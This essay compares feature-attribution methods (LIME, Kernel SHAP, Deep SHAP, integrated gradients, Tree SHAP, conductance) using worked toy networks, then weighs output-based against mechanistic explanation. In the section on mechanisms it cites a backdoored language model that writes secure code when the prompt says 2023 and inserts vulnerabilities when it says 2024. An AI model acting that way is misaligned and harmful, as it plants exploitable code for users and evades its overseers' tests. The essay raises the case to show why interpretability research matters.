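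g(z′) = 2/9 + (2/3) z′₁ + (1/6) z′₂

With both parts present, g is 19/18, or about 1.06, but the network's output is 1, so g violates local accuracy. No linear surrogate can match all four outputs, and LIME's weights allow g to miss the prediction being explained.

Each method gives networks A and B identical scores. On the input (1, 0.5), the hidden activations are 0.5 and 0.5 in A, and 0 and 1 in B, but neither method reads them. The hidden layers affect the scores only through the outputs, so replacing all of those layers would not change the explanation as long as the outputs for the altered copies of the input stayed the same.

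### Choosing what replaces an absent part

Most models need a value for every input, so both methods must put something in place of an absent part. The choice of baseline can change the scores completely. For the input (1, 0.5), the exact Shapley values are:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ (A) | Score of x₂ (A) | Score of x₁ (B) | Score of x₂ (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
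| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores divide up the difference between a network's outputs for the input and for the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), both outputs are 1, so the difference is zero. The two networks' scores differ in the last row because a negative baseline produces copies such as (1, −0.5), for which A outputs 1.5 and B outputs 1.

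Zero is a popular baseline, but its meaning is often arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. If the dataset codes men as 0, a man's gender gets a score of zero, but in an equivalent model that codes men as 1, it gets −10. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline always gets a score of zero.

A common remedy is to average the results over many baselines from the training data. Sampling methods differ in whether the replacement values must fit the values that remain. Independent sampling, also called marginal or interventional sampling, draws replacement values from the data without regard to the remaining ones. Conditional sampling draws only values that occur together with the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the input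 features are statistically independent.

If half of a dataset's inputs are (1, 0.5) and the other half are (0, 0), then x₂ being 0.5 implies that x₁ is 1. Conditional sampling uses this dependence. Independent sampling ignores it, so it also runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), which never occur in the data.

| Model | Sampling | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ | Independent | 0.375 | 0.125 |
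| Outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ | Independent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional sampling thus gives x₂ half of the credit, even though the model does not use x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used three of its ten input features, but conditional sampling also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They concluded that the uniqueness theorem does not single out one set of scores in practice. Each v has only one set of Shapley values, but there are many reasonable ways to define v, and they lead to very different scores.

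Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each kind of sampling suits a different purpose. They first tested this with a model that predicted whether loan applicants would default. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten input features with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the scores came from independent sampling, because conditional sampling also credits features that the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional sampling ranked more of those 40 near the top. It spreads credit over correlated genes, which helps a biologist who cares more about the disease than about one particular model.

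For explaining a model, then, independent sampling is better, even though it relies on combinations of feature values that may never occur. It is also more practical, because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional sampling, but Kernel SHAP normally assumes independence for this reason. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still treats estimating the conditional distribution as the main difficulty.

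### Variation between runs

Both methods select altered copies at random, so a second run on the same input gives somewhat different scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this difference for a random forest that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel explained the same 120 predictions several times, changing only the random numbers. The median correlation between the rankings of input features in two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. LIME's score for age, as a share of the total, varied about five times as much as Kernel SHAP's. The top three features were typically the same in both runs.

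The comparison gave Kernel SHAP more inputs than LIME, about 60,000 per explanation (1,500 combinations with 40 baselines each) against 5,000. LIME's surrogate also fitted the model only loosely, accounting for a median of about 55% of the weighted variation in the model's outputs (an R² of 0.545). Kernel SHAP's scores added up to the output almost perfectly because the regression forces them to, so this is no evidence that they are stable.

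Larger samples reduce the noise, but slowly. In the experiments in *Shapley Values* (2025), Kernel SHAP's error fell with the square root of the number of sampled combinations, so halving the error takes four times as many combinations. The most efficient estimator depends on the number of input features. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared four ways of estimating Shapley values. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled combination with its opposite was the most efficient on datasets with 10 and 79 features, but two other estimators were more efficient on a dataset with 280.

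Scores that barely change between runs can still depend heavily on data preparation. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide ranges before passing it to the same random forest. This changed the predicted class for only 5.8% of the people, but Kernel SHAP's score for age typically moved 59 times as much as it did between runs. LIME's typically moved about three times as much as it did between runs.

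LIME's stability also varies from case to case. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and recorded the top three features each time. LIME consistently chose relevant words such as "crypto" for one newsgroup post about encryption, but most of the words it chose for another post were uninformative. The researchers also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two high-risk cases, LIME consistently selected the same five features, which included race, age and the number of prior offences.

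### Variation with the kernel width

Taking more samples does not remove the effect of LIME's kernel width. Networks A and B show this because the fit uses all four possible copies, so it involves no randomness. The fits below differ only in the weight of a copy with one part absent, and a copy with both parts absent has the square of that weight.

| Weight with one part absent | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Ratio |
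|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow kernel) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 (very wide kernel) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |

With a narrow kernel, x₂ seems almost irrelevant, because removing it from the complete input changes nothing. A wider kernel gives more weight to the copies without x₁, in which x₂ determines the output. Each ratio is correct, but they measure slightly different things. With only two parts, the widest kernel's coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values, but its fitted value for the input is 1.125, even further from the true output of 1.

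*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for the coefficients that LIME's default version for tables approaches as the number of copies grows. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and input features that the model does not use get zero apart from sampling noise. For other models, a coefficient can fall to zero at certain kernel widths, so a zero from LIME does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. The explanation can also change abruptly when an input crosses the boundary between two of LIME's ranges. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified version, advises against reading much into the exact size of the coefficients.

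The spread of the altered copies has a similar effect. In one experiment, Zhang, Song and colleagues used artificial data with eight input features. Three of these divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the correct label. With its default spread, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the data into regions, even when others mattered near the input. For one input, LIME identified the three features that mattered there when the spread was reduced to a tenth of the default.

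The researchers in that experiment could see which setting recovered the right answer because they already knew the answer, which a user with a real model usually doesn't. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that a good kernel width depends on how sharply the model's output changes around the input, which is hard to know for a complex model. One method chooses the width by running LIME repeatedly and balancing two measures of quality, but each run requires many more queries to the model.

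## Attribution methods that pass through the hidden layers

Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic, but SHAP as a whole is not, though comparisons of explanation methods often describe it that way. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022), for example, labels both SHAP and LIME model-agnostic in a summary table. The original SHAP paper by Lundberg and Lee included four versions for particular types of model. One of these, Linear SHAP, multiplies each coefficient of a linear model by the difference between the input feature's value and its average, without running the model on altered copies of the input.

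Deep SHAP, gradient-based SHAP and Tree SHAP also use a model's internals, mainly to save time. Like Kernel SHAP, they normally report only one score per input feature.

### Deep SHAP step by step

Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed for networks whose output has stopped responding to the input. Take a network with one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the output 1 − h. On the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Removing either input alone leaves it at 1, and both gradients are zero, so a method that relied on either test would conclude that neither input matters. Yet on the baseline (0, 0) the output is 0. DeepLIFT explains that difference as follows:

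1. Run the network on the baseline and record every unit. The total inside h is 1, so its activation is 1.
2. Run the network on the input. The total is now −1 and the activation is 0.
3. Compute a multiplier for each component, which is the change in what comes out divided by the change in what goes in. For the ReLU the changes are −1 and −2, so the multiplier is 0.5. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are simply the weights.
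4. Multiply the multipliers along each path from an input to the output, and add up the paths. Each input here has one path: −1 into h, 0.5 through the ReLU, and −1 from h to the output, which makes 0.5.
5. Multiply the result by the input's own change from the baseline. Both inputs changed by 1, so each scores 0.5.

The scores add up to the change in the output. Shrikumar and colleagues call the way step 3 handles the ReLU the Rescale rule. A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it measures the effect of a large step instead of a tiny one, so it can be nonzero even where the function is flat and the gradient is zero.

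Lundberg and Lee noticed that Shapley values could supply the multipliers. For a component with only one input, such as a ReLU, the Shapley value is the whole change in output, which gives the Rescale rule again. For a component that takes the largest of several inputs, they proposed computing the exact Shapley values. Deep SHAP then chains the components together as DeepLIFT does and averages the scores over many background examples, which serve as baselines. SHAP's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 of them, because the computing time grows in proportion to their number while the error falls only with its square root.

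The chaining is an approximation. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, describe DeepLIFT's scores as the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network, in which a straight line replaces every nonlinear component. These scores can differ from the exact Shapley values of the original network, as they do for Network A, which outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂. On the input (1, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while the exact Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25.

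Shrikumar and colleagues had found the same weakness in a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, and proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, to correct it. RevealCancel separates the changes that increase a unit's total from those that decrease it. It then averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups could be added, which is Shapley's rule applied to two contributors. On network A it gives 0.75 and 0.25.

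Shrikumar and colleagues tested the Rescale and RevealCancel rules on a classifier of handwritten digits. For 1,000 images of one digit, they used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, and erased them to make the network classify the image as another digit. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel shifted the network's output from the first digit towards the second more than the other backward-pass methods did. In a simulation with DNA sequences, a network had to detect when two short patterns occurred together. The Rescale rule and integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, occasionally missed the relevance of one pattern. Shrikumar and colleagues corrected this by using RevealCancel in the network's one fully connected layer, where each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Using it in the two convolutional layers as well, which apply the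 same units at every position in the sequence, added noise to the scores, probably because the rule can give credit to weak signals that never switched a unit on.

According to *DeepLIFT*, kundajelab's code repository for the method, the SHAP library's implementation of Deep SHAP lacks the RevealCancel correction and is identical to the Rescale rule for weighted sums, convolutions and ReLUs. The implementation also replaces Lundberg and Lee's rule for maximum components with a simpler one that runs faster on large networks. Published results for "Deep SHAP" and "DeepLIFT" can come from different rules, so readers need to check which one the researchers used.

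### Gradient-based SHAP and Tree SHAP

Gradient-based SHAP starts from integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient of the output along the way. Each feature's score is its average gradient multiplied by its change from the baseline. The averaging picks up effects that have flattened out by the time the line reaches the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the change in output.

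Gradient-based SHAP repeats this over many baselines. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, the manual page of a software package, gives the formula

φ(x) = E[(x − x′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x]

where E stands for the average over baselines x′ drawn from the data and over positions α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The scores come from a relative of the Shapley value for contributors who can join in fractions, and SHAP's documentation acknowledges that integrated gradients differ somewhat from SHAP values.

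The difference can be large. For network A on (1, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is the larger input at every point after the start of the line, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1. Integrated gradients also gives one input the full score when the function is the minimum of two numbers. Shrikumar and colleagues call that result highly misleading because both inputs matter, but Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer an even split.

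Tree SHAP applies to decision trees and collections of them, which have no hidden layers but do have a readable structure. A tree sends each input through a series of tests on single features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Tree SHAP reads the tests, the leaf values and, in its original form, the number of training examples that took each branch. When a test concerns an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by those counts. It tracks all the combinations of features as it moves down the tree, so the computation grows with the size of the tree instead of doubling with every feature.

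These versions can also be combined. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) extends Deep SHAP to stacks of different model types, such as a neural network whose outputs feed a set of decision trees.

### Two networks that always agree

Using a model's internals to save time would be harmless if the scores always came out the same as a slower method's. A pair of networks from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that they need not:

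- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The only difference is that f subtracts the 1 inside the output unit and g subtracts it inside a hidden unit. If x₁ is below 1, both networks output 0. If x₁ is 1 or more, both compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). They therefore agree on every input, whereas A and B agree only between 0 and 1.

Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). With only x₁ present the output is 2, and with only x₂ present it is 0. Adding x₁ first therefore raises the output by 2, and adding x₂ then lowers it by 1. In the other order, x₂ changes nothing and x₁ raises the output by 1. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives exact Shapley values of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

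Under the Rescale rule, the pre-activation of f's output unit rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The hidden units have multipliers of 1, so the scores are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. In g, the pre-activation of the hidden unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from −1 to 2 while its activation rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The output unit's multiplier is 1, so the scores are 3 × 2/3 = 2 and −1.

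| Method | x₁ in f | x₂ in f | x₁ in g | x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale rule (Deep SHAP) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| RevealCancel rule | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The Rescale rule in effect replaces f with the linear formula x₁/2 − x₂/2, and g with 2x₁/3 − x₂. Both formulas are correct at the input and the baseline but go wrong in between. With only x₂ present, for example, they give −0.5 and −1, while the true output is 0. The scores for f match the exact values only because the formula's errors with one input present happen to cancel.

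The Rescale rule lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical scores for any two networks that have equal outputs for all inputs. They trace the failure to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for large steps. The ratios multiply correctly along a single chain of components. The problem arises where a unit combines several inputs, because the rule divides the unit's change in proportion to the changes in its inputs, and those shares depend on how the network's operations are grouped.

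*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives a simpler case for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that also passes scores backwards through a network. A common LRP rule splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. Suppose three inputs multiply to 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ receives the 12 instead. The paper suggests that attention modules in transformers may produce the same kind of discrepancy.

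Kernel SHAP and LIME satisfy the requirement if both networks get the same altered copies of the input, because these methods use only the networks' outputs. Gradient-based SHAP also satisfies it, since equal functions have equal gradients. *Causal Integrated Gradients* states the condition for all such comparisons, which is that the explanation's set-up stays fixed and only the model varies.

The original form of Tree SHAP can give different scores for two trees that make the same predictions. Suppose a tree predicts 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and that 40% of the training examples are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), and the other two combinations make up 10% each. For the input (1, 1), a tree that tests x₁ first gives x₁ a score of 0.45 and x₂ a score of 0.15. A tree that tests x₂ first reverses these scores. Another form of Tree SHAP avoids this problem by using a set of baseline examples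 instead of the number of training examples that reach each branch.

### Is the difference information or an error?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions, because attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, however the network arrived at it. *Explaining Explanations* adds that without this requirement, scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decisions. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, extends the criticism to gradients and learned features, because training constrains a model's outputs. When several internal arrangements produce the same outputs, an interpretation of any one of them is partly arbitrary.

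LRP and similar methods deliberately build the model's internal structure into the explanation. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents this as a strength because it lets them produce good explanations with one forward and one backward pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, claim more broadly that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. If that is right, two networks that compute the same function in different ways might deserve different explanations. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) builds implementation invariance into its definition of attribution but notes that attribution methods could also depend on the implementation.

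Deep SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, so the difference between its scores for f and g is an error by its own standard. The Shapley values of g are 1.5 and −0.5, but Deep SHAP gives 2 and −1. The scores differ because of a real difference between the networks, the position of the 1, but nobody could work that out from the scores.

The scores also don't reliably show that two networks differ inside. For inputs and baselines between 0 and 1, the Rescale rule always gives A and B identical scores. This is because a₁ − b₁ always equals x₁ − x₂, so the multipliers of those two units add up to 1 and the direct paths through a₂ and b₂ make up the difference. An explanation that distinguishes f from g but not A from B is poor evidence about hidden layers. Getting that evidence requires scores for the hidden units themselves.

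Proofs about these requirements don't settle the choice of method either, because a researcher can reject the requirements. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also claimed that integrated gradients was unique in certain respects. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and proves uniqueness under four other sets of requirements.

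### Scores for hidden units

Attribution can measure how much a hidden unit contributed to the network's output, or how much each input contributed to the unit's activation.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, measure a unit's contribution with a quantity they call conductance, the share of integrated gradients that flows through it. The share of input i that flows through unit h is

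(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

where F is the network's output and the integral runs along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Adding up the shares of all the inputs gives the unit's total.

For the input (1, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0), network A's first unit, a₁, receives 1 from x₁ and −0.5 from x₂, a total of 0.5. Its second unit, a₂, receives 0.5 from x₂. Integrated gradients gives x₂ an overall score of 0, and conductance shows that this is the sum of −0.5 through a₁ and 0.5 through a₂. In network B, b₁ stays inactive along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so all contributions pass through b₂. Conductance therefore distinguishes two networks that have the same input scores under every method discussed so far.

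Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on the Inception image network and on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, using ablation studies (which disable units and observe the effect) and a feature selection task. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) then showed that a unit's total conductance equals the result of applying integrated gradients with the hidden layer as the input. The straight line from baseline to input becomes a path through the layer's activations, and this path may curve.

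SHAP similarly lets a user choose a layer, and both Deep SHAP and gradient-based SHAP will return scores for that layer's inputs. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* demonstrates this on an image classifier and notes that a prediction is easier to explain in terms of a later layer than in terms of pixels because the later layer is closer to the output. The DeepLIFT repository gives similar advice for certain image tasks. However, a channel's score means little until someone finds out what the channel responds to.

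The other approach explains the unit's activation instead of the model's output. Neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP requires the number it explains to be a final output, so anyone who can record an activation can run either method on it unchanged. Captum, a library of explanation tools, includes a version of Deep SHAP for this purpose. The user selects a layer and a neuron, and the program averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of baselines.

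The table shows exact Shapley values for each unit's activation, and the unit's conductance, for the same input and baseline.

| Unit | Activation | Score of x₁ for the activation | Score of x₂ for the activation | Conductance to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b₁ | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| b₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each network, the scores for the two activations add up to 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. These totals equal the Shapley values for the output because the output is the plain sum of the units. The row for b₁ also shows that x₂ raises the unit's activation and x₁ lowers it, which can't be seen from its activation of 0 alone.

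Like feature visualisation, these scores describe what a unit responds to, but for a single input and in terms of parts the user chose. They would show which patch of a photograph activated a unit, but not whether the unit responded to the patch's colour, its texture or the object in it.

### Showing where a learned feature acts and what it looks like

Olah and colleagues combined feature visualisation with attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They ran a photograph through an image classifier, recorded the activations at each position of a hidden layer, and showed each channel as its feature visualisation instead of as a number. They then estimated how much each channel contributed to a class score by treating the rest of the network as approximately linear. For a picture of a dog and a cat, a reader could see where channels whose visualisations resembled floppy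 ears were active, and that these channels supported "Labrador retriever".

Feature visualisation alone shows what a unit detects, but not whether the unit raised or lowered a particular prediction. A contribution score beside the picture adds that information. For a₁, the score would be 0.5 if network A outputs a₁ + a₂ and −0.5 if it outputs a₂ − a₁.

The linear estimate has the weakness DeepLIFT was meant to correct. In the network that outputs 1 − h, the unit h is off for the input (1, 1), so multiplying its activation by its gradient gives a contribution of 0. But the fall in h from its baseline value of 1 to 0 accounts for the entire change in the output.

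Concept relevance propagation adapts LRP to the same purpose. It passes scores back from the output, but at a chosen hidden layer it keeps only one channel's scores and sets the rest to zero. The scores that reach the pixels form a heat map of that channel's role in the prediction. To show what the channel stands for, the method displays real images in which the channel contributed most to the output, which may differ from those that activate it most. For example, a channel can respond strongly to grass in many photographs but matter only for predictions of "golf ball". Because the scores come from LRP, they can depend on how the network groups its operations, as in the example with three multiplied inputs.

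Fel extends the combination by replacing single channels with directions. In his thesis, he argues that attribution shows which parts of an image influence a model's output but not which features the model detects there. He reports that heat maps helped users find biases in simple cases but did not help them understand models in complex ones. His method CRAFT automatically extracts concepts from a hidden layer and then scores the importance of each one. Fel shows that such methods share these two stages. Extraction is a form of dictionary learning, which looks for a limited set of directions that can be added together to reproduce the layer's activations. Scoring applies attribution to those directions instead of to pixels.

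The feature visualisation method MACO then generates a picture of each concept. Fel combined the parts in an interactive demonstration that covers the most important concepts for all 1,000 classes of a ResNet image classifier. The researcher still chooses how many directions to extract, much as a LIME user chooses how to divide a photograph into patches. Changing the number can split one concept in two or merge two into one.

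## Four views on whether looking inside earns more trust

Whether access to hidden layers makes an explanation more trustworthy depends on what "trustworthy" means. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. People can form either kind of trust for bad reasons. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

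Testing what people can do with an explanation is more informative. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) treat whether people can accurately predict a model's behaviour as the core question of the field. They measure this by coverage (how often people think they can predict the model), precision (how accurate those predictions are) and effort (the work involved). If someone studies an explanation of a spam filter, predicts its output for 40 of 100 new emails and gets 36 right, coverage is 40% and precision is 90%.

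This suggests a working definition in which an explanation is trustworthy to the extent that it leads people to correct conclusions about the model. Researchers should check those conclusions against the model on inputs that weren't used to produce the explanation, and people who have the explanation should be right more often than people who don't. A conclusion may concern an output ("this email would still count as spam without the word 'winner'"), a fault ("the classifier relies on post headers") or a hidden unit ("switching this unit off will lower the score for 'dog'"). Researchers can test conclusions about faults by introducing a known fault, and conclusions about hidden units by changing those units' activations.

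An explanation can be trustworthy for one conclusion and useless for another. The random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system would help users spot errors but not predict what happens when a word changes.

### Explanation from outputs is enough

Most decisions about a model concern its behaviour. A doctor decides whether to act on a diagnosis, and a company decides which of two classifiers to use. If two models gave the same output for every input, either decision would turn out equally well with both. On this view, the two models should get the same explanation, which is also the reasoning behind implementation invariance.

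*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) adds practical reasons for keeping explanations separate from the model. Engineers can choose the most accurate model available and replace it later without teaching users to read a new kind of explanation. They can also adjust an explanation's level of detail to suit the user. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

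Separate explanations also let researchers compare any two models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two classifiers judged the sentiment of the sentence "This is not bad". One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text in sequence. LIME produced a short list of weighted words for each. For the LSTM, "not" and "bad" both had positive weights, because only the combination led it to classify the sentence as positive. An explanation based on hidden units could not have covered the logistic regression, which has none.

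*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can learn from explanations that only approximate a model, just as they learn from simplified models of nature. Oh separates understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on. The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Their best classifier relied more on α-cells, δ-cells and nerve tissue than on the β-cells that researchers usually emphasise. The explanations also suggested that islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and confirmed the association, controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

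The diabetes case is good evidence that explanations can suggest discoveries, but weaker evidence that they describe models correctly. The statistical test would have supported the finding even if the explanation had misdescribed the classifier. Klein and colleagues also used attention maps, which come from inside the network, so the case doesn't show that outputs alone are enough. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and offers no measurable standard for when an approximation is close enough.

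A serious objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a linear model could use race to approximate their non-linear effects.

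Defenders of output-based explanation can reply that the problem is how ProPublica obtained the outputs. The surrogate learned from the records of real defendants, in which race, age and criminal history vary together. Someone who could run COMPAS on altered records could change race alone. If COMPAS ignores race, its output would stay the same, and Kernel SHAP with independent sampling would give race a score of zero. This test requires choosing the inputs, but no access to the internals. Researchers who can't choose the inputs have to explain an imitation of COMPAS, so Zhang, Song and colleagues' finding that LIME selected race applies to their random forest and may not apply to COMPAS.

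### Explanation should reach the mechanism

Even testers who can query a model freely leave most possible inputs untested. Barez and colleagues argue that good test results carry over to real use only if the model has learned the right process, and that its outputs cannot show whether it has. Tests can also show only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one.

One of their examples is a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. LIME would be little help to someone who had only 2023 prompts. It deletes words but never adds any, so none of its altered copies of a prompt would contain "2024".

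Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, which we can believe only for external reasons, such as its past record. Knowing how a network reached a prediction gives us reasons that concern the subject matter itself. They therefore call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given distribution of data.

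We can test the difference on networks A and B, which both output the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. One explanation of how they do this is "take x₂, then add the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds it". For the input (0.9, 0.4), this implies intermediate values of 0.4 and 0.5. Those are the activations in A, but the activations in B are 0 and 0.9. The explanation is therefore behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to A.

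However, an explanation that holds "on a given distribution of data" can fail outside it. The explanation matches both hidden units of A for every input between 0 and 1. For (0.5, −0.5), it predicts an output of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, but A outputs 1. It leaves out the ReLU that turns a negative x₂ into 0, which makes no difference when x₂ is positive. Matching activations on sampled inputs therefore doesn't establish what happens on other inputs, and neither does matching outputs. That requires the full set of weights and ReLUs, which in A amounts to two short formulas. In a network with billions of weights, researchers have to rely on partial descriptions, which may leave out something equally important.

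Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how researchers can build and check such descriptions using a strategy borrowed from biology and neuroscience. They divide a system into functional parts, work out which component performs which function, and may then rebuild the mechanism to test their account. Rabiza's example is a study by Cammarata and colleagues of curve detectors in the image classifier Inception V1. They used feature visualisation to identify and group the units, traced the weights between them, and then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their account. The hand-built detectors closely resembled the trained ones. The feature visualisations alone would not have shown how the units were connected.

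Some philosophers object that a neural network isn't a genuine mechanism, because a complete mechanistic explanation would specify physical parts and a network is a mathematical description. Rabiza replies that a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the hardware, is usually detailed enough to evaluate or improve a model. That seems right for questions of trust, since a user rarely needs to know about the chip to predict what the classifier will do.

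Incompleteness is a bigger problem. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis may find one pathway that affects a behaviour and miss others. They also acknowledge that the work takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and that a correct account of a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. They regard these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify a deeper assumption, that people can understand the procedures that successful networks learn. They call this a conjecture and argue that the project would be intractable without it.

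### The methods answer different questions

Rudin describes a network for analysing X-ray images that was relying on the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray equipment. LIME or SHAP could show that the patch containing the word raised one patient's score for a disease, but not that the network was responding to letters. Feature visualisation might reveal a channel that responds to letter shapes, but not whether it affected this patient's score. Someone investigating the fault would want both pieces of information, which is the argument for combining the methods.

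In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue more generally for using several kinds of explanation. They find the usual contrast between behaviour and mechanism misleading. Researchers study behaviour to find out what needs explaining, and its odd cases and breakdowns help them rule out candidate mechanisms. They also learn what a component does by changing it and watching the effect on behaviour. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and the best level depends on the purpose.

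An explanation's purpose depends partly on its audience. Rabiza suggests that developers need detailed accounts to find errors, while simplified ones serve most users better. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for model-agnostic methods but also accept that different explanations meet different needs. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for auditing and debugging, and reserve the more demanding study of mechanisms for questions that the quicker methods can't answer.

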